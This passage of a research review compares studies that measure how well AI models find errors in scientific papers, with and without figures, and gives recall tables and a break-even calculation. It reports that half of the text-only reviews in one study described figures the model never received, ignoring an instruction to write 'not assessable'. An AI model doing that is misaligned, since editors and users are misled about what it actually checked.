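The three GPT models ran at a low reasoning setting, which probably held them back. In PRISMM-Bench, when given the conflicting parts, GPT-5 identified 53.6% of the inconsistencies with minimal reasoning and 63.8% with high reasoning, and InternVL3.5-38B scored 14 points lower with reasoning turned off. Zhang and colleagues used the strongest models available at the time, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, only as graders or judges, so how well those models find these contradictions is untested. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over the smaller models suggests that they might do considerably better than the models tested.

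### When the model chooses what to check

In an ordinary review, nobody tells the reviewer which figure is flawed, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could choose which ones to check. The model first listed the five figures or tables most central to the paper's claims, wrote down what the caption and main text said about each, and ranked the three that most needed checking. It was then asked to review the paper again and check those three. This used about twice as many tokens as a single review, and the diagnosis rate was 4.8%, close to the rate without help.

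One cause is that the shortlist often left out the flawed figure, which was among the top three in 34% of the runs and among the top five in 58%. The model ranked the figures by importance, but authors can make a mistake in any figure, and they may well check the central ones most carefully. The method would work better on the invented paper, whose main claim rests on Figure 3, than on a paper with a mislabelled diagram in its appendix.

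The shortlist did not help even when its three figures included the flawed one. In those 64 runs, the models diagnosed the flaw 4 times, the same number as on the same papers with no help. They diagnosed it 13 times when the prompt named only the flawed figure and asked about consistency. The models may check each figure less carefully when given three at once, or naming a single figure may be a stronger hint that something is wrong. The team had not planned this comparison. A prompt that named the figure without asking about consistency led to 10 diagnoses, and the difference between that and the shortlist's 4 could be chance.

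### Choosing, aligning and judging

Zhang and colleagues divide the task into three steps. For the invented paper, the model must choose to check Figure 3, connect the point where the curves cross with the words "at every size", and judge that the two can't both be right. Naming the figure does the first step for the model and makes diagnosis almost five times as common, so choosing what to check is clearly a serious obstacle. But about 80% of the reviews still fail when the figure is named, so most of the failures can't be due to choosing alone.

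The graders also recorded whether each near miss concerned the right element and whether it described the right conflict. The share with the right element but the wrong conflict rose from 9.8% with no help to 41.8% with the figure named. A reviewer making this mistake might object that A's advantage in Figure 3 is small, without noticing that it disappears above 7 billion parameters.

The experiment measures only what the models wrote, so it can't show which of the later steps fails. A model can omit a contradiction because it misread the legend, never connected the figure with the claim, or saw the conflict but considered it unimportant. Reviews are also selective, so a model may notice a mislabelled panel and leave it out in favour of larger problems. To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask the same model about the same flaws in stages: what the figure shows at the relevant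 point, what the text claims about it, and whether the two agree.

A reviewing system could avoid having to choose which figure to check by making a separate call for each one, naming the figure in that call. Zhang and colleagues suggest a version of this but did not test it. Its usefulness would depend on how often it raised false alarms. With the flawed figure named, 44% of the reviews alleged a contradiction, but the graders accepted only 20% as finding the documented one. If models made allegations about sound figures at a similar rate, a paper with ten figures would receive about four allegations, most of them false.

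## Whether withholding figures makes reviewers miss errors

Naming a figure in the prompt makes a model more likely to diagnose a flaw in it, but this doesn't show how much seeing the figure helps. A more direct test is to give a model the same papers with and without their figures and count the known errors it finds each time. Three studies include such a test, and in two of them some models found more errors when the figures were missing. A reader could find nearly all of the errors in those two tests without looking at a figure, which makes this result less surprising.

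### Errors that authors have acknowledged

Son and colleagues built the SPOT benchmark from withdrawal notices on arXiv and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers anonymously report problems in published papers. They used GPT-4o to remove comments that did not point to a specific place in the paper or that relied on outside evidence, such as a photograph that also appears in another paper. To make it less likely that the models had seen the errors in training, they looked for papers from 2024 or later. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had confirmed it and annotators found that it was still visible in the archived PDF.

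This left 83 papers in ten fields, containing 91 errors. Authors corrected 59 of the errors and retracted their papers over the other 32. The three largest categories are errors in equations or proofs (37), duplicated or manipulated images (27), and values that disagree between text, tables and figures (18). Duplicated images were so common at first that the team removed some to keep them from dominating the benchmark.

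A model receives the whole paper, on average about 12,900 tokens of text and 17.5 images. It has to list each error with its location and a description. A reported error counts as correct only if its location matches that of a known error and GPT-4.1 judges that the two descriptions refer to the same mistake.

Ten models reviewed each paper eight times. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average recall of 21.1% and precision of 6.1%, so it made about 15 unmatched reports for each correct one. Some of these could be real errors that the authors never acknowledged, but when experts examined reports by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a few of the papers, they confirmed only one new error, a surface area in square centimetres that should have been in square metres.

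Results also varied from run to run. The standard deviation of recall was 4.4 points for o3 and 5.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged only 10.1%. No model besides these two averaged more than 6.0%. Over four runs, o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once, far more than in a typical single run, so a model that misses an error in one run may find it in another.

The averages hide large differences between types of error. The table shows the share of errors that each model found at least once in four runs.

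| Model | Equations and proofs | Duplicated images | Inconsistent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.5% | 0.0% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.4% | 5.5% | 36.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 3.0% | 34.9% | 29.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5% | 25.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5% | 41.1% | 19.2% |

These values come from the benchmark's detailed results. The main text differs slightly in places, such as 44.4% for GPT-4.1 on duplicated images.

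The best model overall never found a duplicated image, although it received the images. GPT-4.1 found many duplicated images but almost no errors in equations. Son and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are good at equations and weak on figures. That fits o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet found more duplicated images with reasoning on than off, so reasoning probably doesn't cause the weakness on figures.

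GPT-4.1's results for duplicated images may also overstate how well it compares pictures. A model that often flags duplication in figures with many similar panels will sometimes be right by luck. The scores by category measure only recall, not how many error-free figures GPT-4.1 flagged.

Newer models do better on SPOT's mathematical errors, as Google's tests showed, but those tests did not cover the duplicated images.

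### Removing the figures from SPOT

To measure the effect of figures, Son and colleagues selected the 48 errors that a reader can detect from text alone. This excluded all the duplicated images and every data inconsistency that can't be detected without a figure, so most of the remaining errors are in equations or proofs. The models then reviewed the papers again without images. The table gives average recall on the 48 errors, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

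| Model | Text and images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.6% (7.1) | 25.7% (7.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.7% (8.6) | 6.9% (3.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% (0.9) | 8.4% (2.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 2.9% (2.3) | 5.0% (2.3) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9% (2.1) | 5.8% (3.1) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0% (0.0) | 4.7% (2.2) |
| Qwen3-235B | – | 15.4% (6.2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 14.8% (3.8) |

Eight of the ten models that accept images had higher recall without them, though the gain was less than two points for four of those eight. GPT-4.1 went from finding about one error in every four runs to finding four in each run. o3 found fewer errors without images, dropping from about 17 per run to 12. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, found more of these errors than every multimodal model except o3.

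Son and colleagues suggest that figures usually distract the models, but that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro use them to understand the paper. The detailed results offer some support for distraction. In four runs, GPT-4.1 found 1.5% of the equation and proof errors with images and 18.1% without them. When it had the images, it may have used its few error reports on suspicious pictures and neglected the proofs.

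However, most of the equation errors are in mathematics, physics and computer science, and pure mathematics papers often have few figures to distract a reviewer. The images may have included more than figures, because the parser that prepared the papers also took screenshots of tables and equations. If the models received those screenshots, even a paper with no figures could have come with many images. Removing them would then also have removed a second copy of each equation, leaving the models no chance to notice damage from parsing. That could explain why o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best multimodal models on equations, did worse without the images.

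### Inserting errors into conference papers

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested a different set of errors on two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The study used 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, after both models' training cutoffs, and inserted 145 errors into 55 of them by editing sentences. One edit changed a 2.25× speed-up to 2.5× in the abstract but not in the results. Others reversed a conclusion or described a falling curve as rising.

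After the edits, the text usually still contained evidence against the false sentence. Only nine errors were purely visual, meaning that only the picture contradicted the edited sentence. Even if figures had let the models find all nine, overall detection would have risen by only 6 points.

Each model reviewed each version of a paper three times. One prompt was for an ordinary review, and the other added an instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the claims about figures against the images.

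| Model | Prompt | Text only | Text with figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Ordinary review | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | With checking instruction | 22% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large | Ordinary review | 18% | 14% |
| Pixtral-Large | With checking instruction | 25% | 25% |

Overall, the models detected 12.1% of the errors with the ordinary prompt and 22.2% with the checking instruction. A similar instruction produced no clear gain in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The results may differ because most of the errors in Alharbi's study were conflicts between two pieces of text, while those in Zhang's were flaws in figures.

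Supplying figures lowered detection in three of the four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. The odds of detecting an error were 1.53 times as high with text alone, a statistically significant difference. The effect varied by type of error. Pixtral-Large found 36% of the contradictory numbers with text alone and 20% with figures, but it did slightly better with figures on invalid statistical claims. Qwen2.5-VL-72B found almost none of the contradictory numbers either way, and neither model found any of the reversed trends.

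Both models also gave higher scores when they were given the figures. With text alone, they gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10, whereas human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. Adding figures raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's averages by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral-Large's by 0.1 to 0.2. The higher scores can't reflect successful checks of the figures, because Alharbi reports that neither model reliably verified any of the visual errors against the image.

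Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had not received, although the review form included an instruction to write "not assessable" when figures were missing. An editor therefore can't assume from a detailed comment on Figure 3 that the reviewer received the figure.

In this study, Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers, and judged whether each review had found each error. This may have raised its own scores, but it is less likely to explain why detection fell when figures were included, since the same model judged both versions. Alharbi rechecked 63 of the judgements and agreed with 92.1%. Disagreement of 8% is large relative to a detection rate of 12%, but it would distort the comparison only if the judge made more mistakes with one kind of input than with the other.

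### Errors that only the picture reveals

Zhang and colleagues tested flaws whose evidence is only in a figure, which the other two experiments mostly leave out. Before reading any reviews, they divided their 31 papers by where the evidence of the flaw was. In 20 papers, it was only in the drawing, such as the route of an arrow or the height of a bar. In the other 11, it was also in the text.

For the text-only reviews, the team replaced the page images with the PDF's text layer, in which a placeholder named each figure but didn't show its contents. Six models reviewed each paper once with the page images and once with only the text. The table shows how many reviews the graders accepted as diagnosing the documented flaw.

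| Input | Evidence only in the figure (20 papers) | Evidence also in the text (11 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0 of 120 | 4 of 66 (6.1%) |
| Page images | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |
| Page images, with the figure named | 19 of 120 (15.8%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) |

The zero is expected, but it is a useful check on the grading because human auditors had found the graders too lenient with other reviews. Here the graders gave no credit for lucky guesses.

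With page images alone, the models made two diagnoses in 120 reviews, compared with zero without the images, a difference that could easily be chance. The images measurably helped the models diagnose these figure-only errors only when the prompt also named the figure, rather than leaving the models to decide for themselves what to check.

The 15.8% has a wide 95% interval, from 8.3% to 24.2%. The reviewers with page images also received the figure's name, while the text-only reviewers did not. Zhang and colleagues point out that they would need to test text-only reviewers given the figure's name before attributing the whole gain to the picture. Such a reviewer would have had no evidence to work from in the 20 papers, so it would probably have scored close to zero, though a lenient grader might have accepted a few guesses.

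On the 11 other papers, models did slightly better with page images than with text, the opposite of Alharbi's result. The difference is only two reviews out of 66, too few to support a conclusion. The two studies also made slightly different comparisons. Alharbi added figures to text, while Zhang and colleagues replaced text with page images, so their models also had to read the prose from the images.

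The text-only reviews mentioned the flawed figure about as often (43.0%) as the reviews based on page images (40.9%). This agrees with Alharbi's finding that models readily discuss figures they haven't received.

More surprisingly, text-only reviews were more likely to claim that two parts of the paper contradicted each other. Two other models judged that 36.0% of them did so, compared with 22.6% of reviews based on page images. The reviewing models may find it easier to compare statements when both are text. They may also have mistaken damage in the text layer, such as a table that lost its columns, for a contradiction in the paper. Nobody checked how many of the claims were true, so it is unclear whether the text-only reviews found more real contradictions or made more false claims.

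### Why the results seem to conflict

The result depends largely on which errors are chosen. In the invented paper, Table 2 is enough to refute the paper's claim without Figure 3, so removing the figure would test only whether it helps or hinders a reviewer who doesn't need it to find the error.

All 48 errors in SPOT's figure test are of this kind, and so are 136 of Alharbi's 145. These experiments can show whether including figures does harm, but they have little or no chance of showing the main benefit. The 20 papers with figure-only flaws can show that benefit, but they don't measure the harm.

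Seeing figures could make a reviewer miss other errors because a review has limited room, and comments about figures may take the place of checks on the text. Images also make the input longer, which could make errors harder to find. In another test on SPOT, Son and colleagues gave five models only the page that contained the error, for 36 errors outside the equation category. Recall rose by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 for o3, by about 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, and not at all for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The gains are consistent with extra material making errors harder to find, but the test removed most of the text as well as most of the images, so it can't separate their effects.

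Images could also change how a model works on the text. In the earlier arithmetic tests, a model that received a question as an image wrote out much less of its reasoning. If figures have a similar effect on a review, the model might compare fewer numbers. Alharbi's higher scores suggest that polished figures might also give the model a better impression of the paper and make it less critical.

Adding the same number of irrelevant images, such as figures from an unrelated paper, would help distinguish these explanations. If error detection fell just as much, the cause would be the extra input. If it fell only with the paper's own figures, the cause would more likely be their content or the favourable impression they make.

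Including images doesn't always make a model find fewer text errors. On SPOT, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found more text errors with images than without, and they had the highest recall of the ten models that received images. The harm may be limited to weaker models, although two models are too few to establish a pattern. Alharbi's two models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the size of the loss may be different for current reviewers.

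### When figures are worth including

A reviewer of real papers faces both kinds of error, so the overall effect of figures depends on the mix. Let $v$ be the share of errors whose evidence is only in a figure. Let $d$ be the change in detection on those errors when the reviewer receives the figures, and $\delta$ the change on all other errors, both in percentage points. The net change in detection is

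$$\text{net change} = v \cdot d + (1 - v) \cdot \delta$$

If figures help with the first kind of error and hurt with the second, $d$ is positive and $\delta$ is negative. The gain and the loss cancel when

$$v = \frac{-\delta}{d - \delta}$$

Above this share, figures increase the total number of errors found.

The published results allow a rough illustration. With Alharbi's ordinary prompt, including figures lowered detection by 5 points for one model and 4 for the other, so $\delta$ is about −4.5. This average includes the nine visual errors, but they change it little. On the figure-only errors, Zhang and colleagues' results give a $d$ of 1.7 points for page images alone and 15.8 when the prompt also names the figure.

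With $d = 15.8$, the break-even share is $4.5 / 20.3$, or 22%. With $d = 1.7$, it is $4.5 / 6.2$, or 73%. The next table applies the same values to the mix of errors in each of the three studies.

| Mix of errors | Figure-only share | Net change, $d = 1.7$ | Net change, $d = 15.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | 6% (9 of 145) | −4.1 points | −3.2 points |
| SPOT | 47% (43 of 91) | −1.6 points | +5.1 points |
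| Zhang and colleagues | 65% (20 of 31) | −0.5 points | +8.6 points |

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real reviewer, because it combines a loss measured on two older open-weight models with a gain measured on six commercial ones. The two studies also used different errors, prompts and grading, and one added figures to text while the other replaced text with page images. The break-even shares are also sensitive to small changes in $\delta$. With Alharbi's checking instruction, the average loss was 3 points, which lowers the two shares to 16% and 64%. A model like o3, whose recall on text errors rose with images, has no break-even point because figures help it find both kinds of error.

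The three mixes also reflect how researchers built their tests. Alharbi mostly edited claims that the text could refute, Son and colleagues limited the number of duplicated images, and Zhang and colleagues chose papers for their flawed figures. The share of figure errors in ordinary submissions is unknown and must vary by field. In SPOT, errors in biology papers are mostly duplicated images, while those in mathematics papers are mostly in equations and proofs. A reviewer that receives only text would miss a much larger share of the errors in biology papers than in mathematics papers.

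SPOT also allows a comparison within a single study, if we assume that a text-only reviewer finds none of the 43 errors that require a figure. GPT-4.1's text-only recall of 8.4% on the other 48 errors then becomes 4.4% of all 91, compared with 6.0% with images. For o3, recall is 13.6% without images and 21.1% with them. Nine of the ten models find more errors with images, all except Qwen2.5-VL-72B, though for several of the weaker models the difference is less than one error per run. Even the model whose recall on the text errors seemed to suffer most from images found more errors in total with them.

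A developer could have the system check the text without images and then make a separate call for each figure, rather than use one input for the whole review. If the loss comes from mixing text and images, this would avoid it, and naming one figure per call might bring the gain closer to 15.8 points than to 1.7. None of the three studies tested this arrangement, and the calculations above don't count the false reports it would add.
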